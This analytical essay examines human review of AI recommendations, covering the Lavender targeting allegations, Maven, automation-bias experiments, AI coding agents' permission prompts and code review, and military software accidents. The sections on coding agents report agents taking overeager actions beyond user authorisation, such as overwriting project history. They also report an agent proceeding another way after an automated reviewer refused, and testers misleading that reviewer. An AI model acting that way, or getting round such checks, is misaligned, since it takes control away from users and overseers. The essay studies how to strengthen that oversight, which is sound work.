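Some systems propose people as targets. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 article, describes the method, drawing on a book and a lecture by Israeli intelligence commanders. Engineers give the software data on known militants, and it learns which features they share. The book's examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. The software then scores other people by how closely they resemble the known militants, and commanders choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

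A high score means that a person's data look like a militant's, but the reviewer has to establish whether the person is one. According to the military's statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), analysts must verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own restrictions. Commanders must also weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians.

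Checking a target takes time. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars, an officer cross-checked the evidence that a man was a senior Hamas member, then found out where he lived and when he was at home. Officers could do this because the target list contained only a few dozen people.

### The allegations about Lavender and the denial

Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had used AI to generate targets during the war. The military disputes nearly every point of their account.

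| | Alleged by Abraham's sources | Stated by the Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Scale | As many as 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | No such kill list exists |
| Human review of junior suspects | One check, that the target was male | An independent examination by an analyst |
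| Civilian deaths accepted | Up to 15 or 20 for each junior suspect in the first weeks | An individual assessment for each target |

The sources said the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found 90% of them correct. From then on, officers were to treat the output almost as an order, without looking at the underlying intelligence.

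Four sources gave the figure of 37,000, and several described the male-only check, but the published article attributes the 20 seconds to only one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. Abraham said in +972 Magazine's podcast interview *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wanted at least three sources for a claim based on testimony alone.

The broadest part of the military's denial, that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, is hard to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the military had used it in 2021 but stressed that people took the final decisions. The lecture doesn't show how officers reviewed targets after October 2023.

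Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The 20-second review remains an allegation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

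### What 20 seconds can cover

B. said he reviewed "dozens" of targets a day. If that meant 50, at 20 seconds each, the checks would have taken 1,000 seconds, or 3.5% of an eight-hour shift. Longer checks would have had these effects:

| Time per check | Utilisation of one officer with 50 targets in eight hours | Total time for 37,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3.5% | 206 hours |
| 5 minutes | 52% | 3,083 hours |
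| 30 minutes | 313% | 18,500 hours |

Checking 50 targets for half an hour each would have required five officers to keep each officer below 70% utilisation. A hundred officers at 70% utilisation could have checked all 37,000 names in about 33 days.

B. presumably had other duties, so the table does not show how much spare time he had. But if his figures are roughly right, the number of targets alone does not explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each. He could have spent five minutes on each and still had almost half the shift left. The short review looks more like a choice about how to use officers' time. Another of Abraham's sources defended that choice, saying that junior militants did not justify the time and that the army accepted the resulting errors.

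Twenty seconds is long enough to listen to a recording and judge whether the speaker is a man, but too short to find out who has been using a phone or whether two people with the same name have been confused. Checking only that the target was male could not catch the most common mistake, which, according to B., occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

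Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 are women. A reviewer who checks only that each target is male removes the ten women and approves the other 990 people, including 90 marked by mistake. The error rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%.

The alleged 10% error rate is uncertain. A random sample of several hundred is large enough to give a reasonable estimate, but that estimate applies only to the threshold and the definition of a militant in use at the time. B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that under broader definitions the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

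Most people in Gaza are not militants, so even a small rise in the rate at which Lavender wrongly marked non-militants would have added thousands of mistakes. If 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had wrongly marked about one in 600 non-militants. If it had wrongly marked one in 200, it would have made more than 11,000 mistakes.

If the allegations are true, Lavender performed about as well as the army's test had predicted, and the human review did little to correct its errors. "Automation bias" would poorly describe an officer who was following instructions to accept the output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin make the same distinction in general terms, and hold senior officers responsible when the procedures they set tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

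### Maven and the war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. Before 2026, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this comparison from earlier research at Georgetown University. They also report that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Neither figure measures how long officers spent checking each target or how many proposals they rejected.

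For the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026, the paper relies on a Bloomberg report from March, which said that US Central Command had used Maven extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes, when it had once taken hours or days. The paper calls such systems a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short period.

This account covers the speed of the whole process. It does not link any particular strike to a Maven recommendation, and the system can also process targets that AI did not propose. The length of human review will matter even more if practice follows the doctrine revised in April 2026, under which AI would initiate some actions while people monitored them.

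### Experiments on accepting an AI's advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised on five images. In each of the ten rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden.

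After most answers, participants received a suggestion and could change their minds. The researchers attributed it at random to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomised whether the suggestion was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had correctly identified every practice aircraft switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none.

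These figures measure reliance on AI, which is not always a mistake. About half the suggestions were correct, so someone who changed their answer may have been right to do so. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured errors directly in a later study. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they saw, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested than under the other description, which made little difference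 to the civilians.

The study cannot establish whether military training explains the difference. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. They got 77% correct in practice, compared with 52%, although the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report a doubtful finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust far more common than automation bias. They say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But they counted 516 trials for the cadets, close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). The 45% therefore probably counts as rejections many cases in which people kept a correct answer because the AI had agreed with it.

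Neither experiment can establish how often real target reviewers catch errors. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas reviewers using Lavender reportedly started with a name it had already marked. The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time. An earlier review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has just seen nine correct proposals may therefore be less alert when checking the tenth.

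### What a reviewer needs to see

In the UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) argues that an interface gives people effective control only if they can achieve their goals with it and have adequate training. The interface should let them monitor the system and override or deactivate it. It can also show the system's status and, when they operate the system remotely, the conditions around it.

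Puscas was writing about weapons, but an officer approving a list of targets has similar needs. The system's status would include the current threshold, the error rate measured at that threshold and the date of the last test. The officer would also need to see the evidence behind a score, how old it was and whether anything contradicted it. A screen that showed only a high score would leave out important facts, such as that a phone had changed hands the week before.

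Puscas warns that dashboards showing how an AI reached its conclusion add complexities of their own, which can compromise human control. Operators' training can also become outdated if a system continues to learn. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research suggesting that the best designs prompt people to verify the output independently. For example, a system could show the officer the evidence first and reveal the machine's score only after the officer had recorded a judgement, though this would take much longer than 20 seconds.

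### More time for judgement or more targets

Supporters of AI targeting argue that faster analysis can reduce harm. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the Israeli military's claim that Gospel, a separate system that proposes buildings as targets, helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Software that gathers scattered records could give an analyst more time to interpret them. Human judgement is also fallible, especially in war. B. told Abraham he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

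Forces could also use the time to wait. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a proposal by analyst Larry Lewis for "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed vehicle moves closer to identify a possible threat before anyone fires. The military would risk the vehicle to avoid killing the wrong person.

Critics reply that commanders may use the time saved to attack more targets. Suppose a team has 40 hours of analysts' time a day and each target takes two hours, so it can process 20 a day. If software cuts the work to half an hour per target, the team can process the same 20 and spend the other 30 hours on second checks, or it can process 80 and have no time left for second checks.

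Abraham's sources described something like the second choice. B. said that superiors shouted at officers to produce more targets. Another source said that when attacks slowed, he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. RUSI's commentary also concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. This testimony supports the critics' view of Gaza, although the military disputes it. The testimony does not show that Maven's users made the same choice.

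For each proposal, the system could log the threshold, the evidence the reviewer opened, the time spent and the decision. If reviews become shorter whenever the queue grows, the workload is determining how carefully people check. Investigators could also have a second team review a random sample of approved targets, with ample time and without knowing the first team's decision.

If reviewers reject only 1% of proposals, the machine could be almost always right, or the reviewers could be approving nearly everything, right or wrong. To find out which, a military could insert proposals it knew to be false into realistic exercises, where no approval could lead to a strike. If reviewers rejected 45 out of 50 false proposals, they would be catching about 90% of the errors. If they rejected only five, their approval would add little protection.

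## AI coding agents and the people who approve their work

Planting false proposals among real ones is easier in software than in a military exercise, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in which they approved or refused commands. Once in each session, the organisers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and 86% of the testers approved it.

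A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by choosing and taking a series of actions. While it works, the user answers permission prompts, each about a single action, to protect their computer and data from what the agent is about to do. Afterwards, a colleague may review the finished code to protect the product from the agent's mistakes.

### From a request to a merged change

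Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in how a shop's website calculates delivery dates. The agent searches the project's files, edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries another edit. It may also need to download a software package or run a script.

A coding agent is semi-autonomous while it waits for a user's answer to a permission request, and the product and its settings determine when it asks. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the company's agent, Claude Code, could read files by default but had to ask before changing them or running most commands. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. According to OpenAI, the user can approve an action outside the sandbox once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

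The developer then usually submits the work as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the team's shared code. A reviewer looks at the changed lines, may comment or ask for revisions, and approves the request. If the change causes problems after the merge, the team can undo it with a revert.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

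As with proposed military targets, the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether requests are being properly reviewed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can answer prompts on the user's behalf, approved 99.1% of real requests and refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. Its approval rate was high because nearly all the real requests were acceptable.

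Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users are willing to refuse, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how carefully they look for danger, since they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

The planted command is better evidence because it had a known right answer. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to repeated requests. However, Anthropic does not say whether the command appeared at random times, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

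The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces most prompts. The exact rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the mistake was so common that individual negligence does not explain it well.

### What the prompt leaves out

Neither company's post reports how long users spend on each approval prompt. Anthropic writes that developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Answering 200 prompts would take 33 minutes, or 7% of an eight-hour day, at ten seconds each, and 83% of the day at two minutes each.

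Two minutes is a reasonable allowance because prompts often show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so a careful user would have to open the file and read it. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups.

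Users who click "Always Allow" to dismiss a prompt can grant more permission than they intend. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a new consent system with 16 people who used AI agents. Only three said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. In the conventional system used for comparison, that button gave a tool unrestricted permission, so a user who clicked it to dismiss a harmless request also lost the chance to refuse a dangerous one later.

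Many users turn off prompts deliberately. New users of Claude Code fully auto-approve about 20% of their sessions, and more experienced users grant it more autonomy, according to The Decoder. This can be reasonable, since an action that would be reckless on a company's live database may be harmless on a disposable copy. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that permission decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, its fit with the task and the environment where the agent was running. They also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

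### Fewer prompts and automated checks

The simplest remedy is to let the agent work freely where it can do little harm. Anthropic found that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. However, users must configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer may not work inside the sandbox.

Designers can also rank actions by risk. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. It also recommends checkpoints from which a user can undo the agent's actions, so that safety depends less on catching every mistake beforehand. The consent system in *Options, Not Clicks* makes a smaller change, limiting each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary. Participants used the button more often than in the conventional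 system, but each click granted less permission.

Letting users write the rules themselves may not help. Salerno and her co-authors describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. User-written rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either individual approvals or an automated reviewer did. People had explicitly approved most of those actions as they came up.

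Anthropic and OpenAI now offer automated pre-screening, in which a second AI model reviews risky actions. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues put the general reduction in interruptions at about 200-fold, but warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused.

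Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. It allows searches and edits within the project, and sends most other actions through a two-stage check. Anthropic measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast first filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
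| First filter, then a slower check of what it flagged | 0.4% | 17% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to complete the task. The company had only 52 real examples, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The company chose the second arrangement, accepting more misses to avoid frequent interruptions.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%, but the danger in those commands was obvious. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An attentive user has an advantage in these cases because they know what they meant. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode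 is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user may then have to judge a difficult action without having followed the work that led to it, much as Bainbridge described for plant operators. Users may pay more attention to rare prompts than to constant ones, but neither company's post measures how well they respond.

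### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

Even if the prompts are automated, someone still has to review the finished code, and there may be much more of it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

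Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of the increase. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers' main estimate was that adopting and using the tools multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46, though developers had not adopted them at random.

Because the number of developers also grew, the company's total volume of pull requests rose 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

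| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment in a human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had reached a limit and could not write more feedback as the work increased. An approval without comment is not necessarily careless, since the code may have been fine.

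### What flat revert rates leave open

This change barely showed up in the usual measures of quality. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts decreased slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. If weaker review had let through a lot of code that immediately broke the product, at least one of these measures would probably have shown it.

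A revert, however, requires someone to notice a defect and choose to undo the whole change. Suppose that 4% of changes are defective and the team reverts half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If the defect rate doubles to 8% but the team finds and reverts only a quarter of the defective changes, the revert rate is still 2%. This could happen if fewer people were reading the code, or if the new defects took months to cause trouble. Developers may also repair a defect with a new change, which doesn't count as a revert.

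The number of failures can grow even when the failure rate stays the same. Twenty reverts in 1,000 changes and 62 in 3,100 are both a rate of 2%, but the company's customers may notice the increase. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, more slowly than pull requests overall.

Even a perfect count of defects would not measure the quality of review, because the count also depends on how many defects the code had before review. If the agents wrote better code than people had, human review could have become worse without defects increasing. The automated reviewers may also have replaced people successfully, or human review may never have caught many defects at this company. The data are consistent with each of these explanations, and the researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

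### Review time, defects and understanding

Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code slows reviewers down. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from each of the five agents it examined were merged faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the agents drew more comments. They may have been merged faster because people give agents smaller, better-defined tasks.

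Faster merging may also mean less checking. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for code written without AI. A maintainer would normally want to check work more closely when it comes from someone who does not know the project well, particularly if an agent wrote much of it.

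The evidence on long-term defects is mixed. Research cited by He and colleagues, some of it their own, associates AI tools with more complex code and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later worked on code written with AI found it no harder to maintain than code written without AI.

Reviewers may also understand less of what they approve. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. They found that using AI impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, all of which reviewers need, without significantly improving average efficiency (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). The experiments involved people learning something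 new, so they don't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

Bodkin and his co-authors also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They propose that independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If those people could not, development of that work would stop until they could. Bodkin and his colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make developers check more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

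## Why these problems reach the field, and the tests and rules meant to catch them

A comprehension audit like the one Bodkin and his colleagues propose would test whether people understand a system they already use. In several of the earlier cases, including Aegis, Patriot and the bridge system of USS John S. McCain, someone had noticed a weakness before the accident. Researchers have three main explanations for why such systems reach users and then fail.

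### Normal accidents, reliable organisations and late feedback

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow traced some disasters to two structural features of the technology, complexity and tight coupling. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each event quickly sets off the next, leaving little time to step in. Tight coupling calls for central control because small mishaps spread fast, but complexity calls for local decisions by people who understand the part that has gone wrong. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both demands, so accidents were inevitable in systems with both features.

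Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. The US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines, for example, have excellent safety records despite their complex and dangerous equipment. These researchers credit habits such as learning from failures and deferring to whoever knows most about a problem. They also argue that a good organisation can move authority between headquarters and the front line as needed, which would resolve Perrow's dilemma.

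Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that both schools start too late, after a military has put the system into service. American defence contractors have typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which they write the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the software. Operators first try it near the end, when changing the basic design would be slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage.

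With so little contact, designers may build a confusing interface or fail to foresee how people will use the product. They may also learn of a hazard too late to remove it. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, he said, because it had already spent the money.

In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer measured time with a small error that grew the longer it ran. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1992 that after 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than 500 metres. Specialists had already written a correction but had not treated it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to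 run the computer for so long without restarting it. This was a malfunction rather than an interaction failure, but it fits Ding's argument because developers in regular contact with the crews might have known how long the computer ran.

The three explanations lead an investigator to look for different things:

| | Normal accidents | High-reliability organisations | Late user feedback (Ding) |
|---|---|---|---|
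| Where the cause lies | Complex, tightly coupled technology | Training and culture of the organisation that runs it | Choices by contractors and procurement officials, often a decade or more earlier |
| What an investigator should find | A combination of events that nobody foresaw | Operators who let small mistakes grow | A predictable problem that the development process left in place |
| What would help | Simpler systems with more slack | Better training and more authority for experienced operators | Trials with users while the design can still change |

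### How Ding tests his explanation

Most accidents involve some complexity, some poor training and some bad design, so they fit all three theories to a degree. Ding therefore looks for evidence that only his own theory predicts, such as a known flaw that did not make the system more complex and that training could not have overcome. He also checks whether late feedback caused the complexity or training problems central to the other two theories. He chose the Vincennes, Patriot and McCain accidents because other writers often attribute them to complex software or poorly trained operators, so they are a harder test of his theory.

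His best evidence concerns Aegis. Jaffe, the RCA engineer who had wanted a better altitude display, recalled that the company sent the Navy a requirements document and that the Navy responded with one meeting of a few hours. The General Accounting Office later criticised the Navy's tests of the finished system because simulated threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could guess when one was due because other aircraft left the range beforehand. The auditors had finished their interviews by March 1988, four months before Vincennes shot down the airliner, so knowledge of the shootdown cannot have influenced what people told them.

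Official inquiries often miss this kind of evidence because they seldom examine the design process. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers and none to RCA in the 153-page report on Vincennes.

Ding concedes that the loss of the F/A-18 partly fits Perrow's theory. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, a problem he thinks developers would have struggled to discover. He is less persuasive when he plays down training, because an hour's practice could have taught the crew of the McCain what the emergency button did.

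### The Kessel Run software in Kabul

For contrast, Ding examines a success from August 2021, when the United States and its partners flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul as the Taliban took over Afghanistan. The US Air Force scheduled arrivals and departures with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit. Kessel Run's developers worked in short cycles and revised their products with the people who used them. The unit had taken over from a Lockheed Martin programme that began in 2006 and still had little contact with users ten years after setting its requirements.

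During the 17-day airlift, the tool began to have trouble loading because there were more flights than it was designed to handle. Within 12 hours, Kessel Run's developers had made several fixes. They tried each change on a separate copy of the tool first, while liaison officers told them what the planners needed.

The case adds a different development process to Ding's comparison and shows that developers in close contact with users can repair software quickly. But the tool failed, and its users were able to wait half a day for a repair. Rogers had less than four minutes aboard Vincennes, so even a fast repair could have helped only later crews. Ding also points out that the stakes were lower in Kabul, where a mishap might have left an aircraft without aerial refuelling and forced it to land elsewhere. He does not recommend the same approach for nuclear command and control.

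### What four American cases can establish

Ding's sample has three accidents after a waterfall process and one success after an iterative one. It includes no waterfall successes or iterative disasters, although both surely exist. If 95% of American military software in those decades came from waterfall projects and the process had no effect on safety, three accidents picked at random would still all come from waterfall projects 86% of the time (0.95³). To find an effect, researchers would need accident rates for both kinds of project, adjusted for how dangerous each system's job was.

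Early warnings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because engineers complain about most large projects and investigators search the files only after an accident. Nobody knows how many similar warnings were about systems that then ran safely for 30 years. Ding studied only American cases because he needed access to archives and interviewees, so it is unclear whether his argument holds for countries that buy weapons differently.

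Frequent updates could make some interaction failures more likely. Two of the men at McCain's controls had learned on a ship with a different system, and a navy that changed its consoles every few months would put more sailors at controls they hadn't trained on. Developers who work in short cycles would need to keep familiar controls stable or retrain people with each change.

Even so, early trials with users are a sensible precaution under any of the three theories, because they can reveal needless complexity, training needs and bad displays. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Pentagon has moved in this direction with a memorandum of 30 September 2026, which instructs its office for unmanned systems to prototype a procurement process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers. The memorandum also emphasises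 rapid testing and fielding, which could leave little time to act on what operators report.

### Finding problems on paper

Tests of operability usually begin with a task analysis. For an infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a chosen rate, analysts list the nurse's steps from reading the prescription to starting the pump. For each step, they note what the nurse needs to see, how much time is available and what could go wrong. If the nurse enters 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5.0, the pump will work as designed and deliver the drug ten times too fast. Designers who foresee this can add a limit for each drug or make the decimal point easier to see.

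Larwood and colleagues propose a similar analysis for people who work with AI. They draw the person's activities and the machine's in parallel lanes, mark every point where information passes between them, and list the ways each exchange could fail. In their airport example, one failure is a recommendation that takes the controller too long to understand. They then trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects. A design team can do this before building anything.

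Specialists can also check a design against a list of principles. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) lists 14, drawn from a review of 120 articles and revised after 21 practitioners tried them. One principle is to show current values alongside past ones, so that users can see how fast and in which direction something is changing. A reviewer with this list would probably have objected to Aegis's altitude display. The practitioners' feedback helps to show whether designers can apply the principles, but not whether operators make fewer errors with the resulting designs.

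### Trials with representative users

Analysts at a desk cannot predict everything that tired or hurried people will do. Trial participants should have the same experience and training as the eventual users and work at the busiest pace those users are likely to face, with the interruptions and alarms that would accompany a real fault. Testers who leave out those alarms, as happened with the 737 MAX, make the problem easier and may get a falsely reassuring result.

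*InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording operators' actions in a simulated nuclear control room and looking for sequences in which they often make errors or take unusually long. A long pause may reveal a confusing screen before anyone presses the wrong button. The researchers also use a language model to find labels with similar meanings, such as "Main Pump Start" and "Main Pump Shutdown". They want to reduce the nuclear industry's reliance on expert judgement, which varies between experts.

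Testers often measure how hard the work felt with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, participants rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance (where 100 is failure), effort and frustration. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of these items, they choose the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a participant chooses an item becomes its weight.

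Suppose an operator gives ratings of 80, 10, 90, 40, 70 and 50, in that order, with weights of 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1. The score is

(80×4 + 10×0 + 90×5 + 40×2 + 70×3 + 50×1) / 15 = 74

The plain average of the same ratings is 57, so weighted and unweighted scores are not comparable. There is no agreed score above which work becomes unsafe, and the index is most useful for comparing two designs for the same task. A low score can be misleading, because someone who approves every request without reading it would probably report a low workload, and a driver who has stopped watching the road might too.

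### Accepting the person and the machine together

Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. If reviewers catch half of them, five errors remain, but if the reviewers are rushed and catch only a tenth, nine remain. The machine is 99% accurate either way, so a buyer who tests only the machine will not see the difference.

An acceptance criterion for the software and its reviewers together might allow at most six errors per 1,000 cases after review, with cases arriving at the highest rate expected in use. The unhurried reviewers would meet this criterion, but the rushed ones would not. The buyer could then compare remedies. Software that made only five errors per 1,000 cases would leave 4.5 after rushed review, about as many as the original software would leave if the reviewers had enough time.

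The criterion also needs a limit on false alarms, because reviewers could catch every error by rejecting everything. If they wrongly reject 2% of the 990 correct results, they discard about 20 of them to stop five incorrect ones.

Measuring the catch rate precisely takes many hours of reviewing. Suppose 1% of cases contain an error. If reviewers catch ten of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%, which would leave roughly three to seven missed errors per 1,000 cases. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%, or four to six missed errors. But at a 1% error rate, a test with 100 errors needs 10,000 cases, which take 83 hours to review at 30 seconds each. Testers can save time by planting errors more densely, but reviewers who find a mistake in every second case will probably be more alert than those who find one in every hundred.

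### Three sets of rules

Regulators differ in how much of this testing they require. The table compares the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance on human factors in medical devices, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act.

| | Directive 3000.09 | FDA guidance | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | Trained operators can readily understand the interface, see the system's status and switch functions on and off | Intended users can perform critical tasks without errors that could cause serious harm | The people assigned to oversee the system can understand, monitor, override and stop it |
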